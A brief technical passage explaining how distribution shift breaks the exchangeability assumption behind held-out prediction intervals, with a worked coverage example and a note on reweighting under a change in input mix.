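The argument assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, and distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 on the held-out data, so that 90% intervals extend 1.645 either side of the prediction. If the errors double in new conditions but the stated standard deviation does not change, coverage falls to 59%. If only the mix of inputs has changed, and we know how much more or less common each kind has become, weighting the held-out scores to match restores the guarantee. This does not work for a kind of input that never appeared in the held-out data, because it has no scores to weight.
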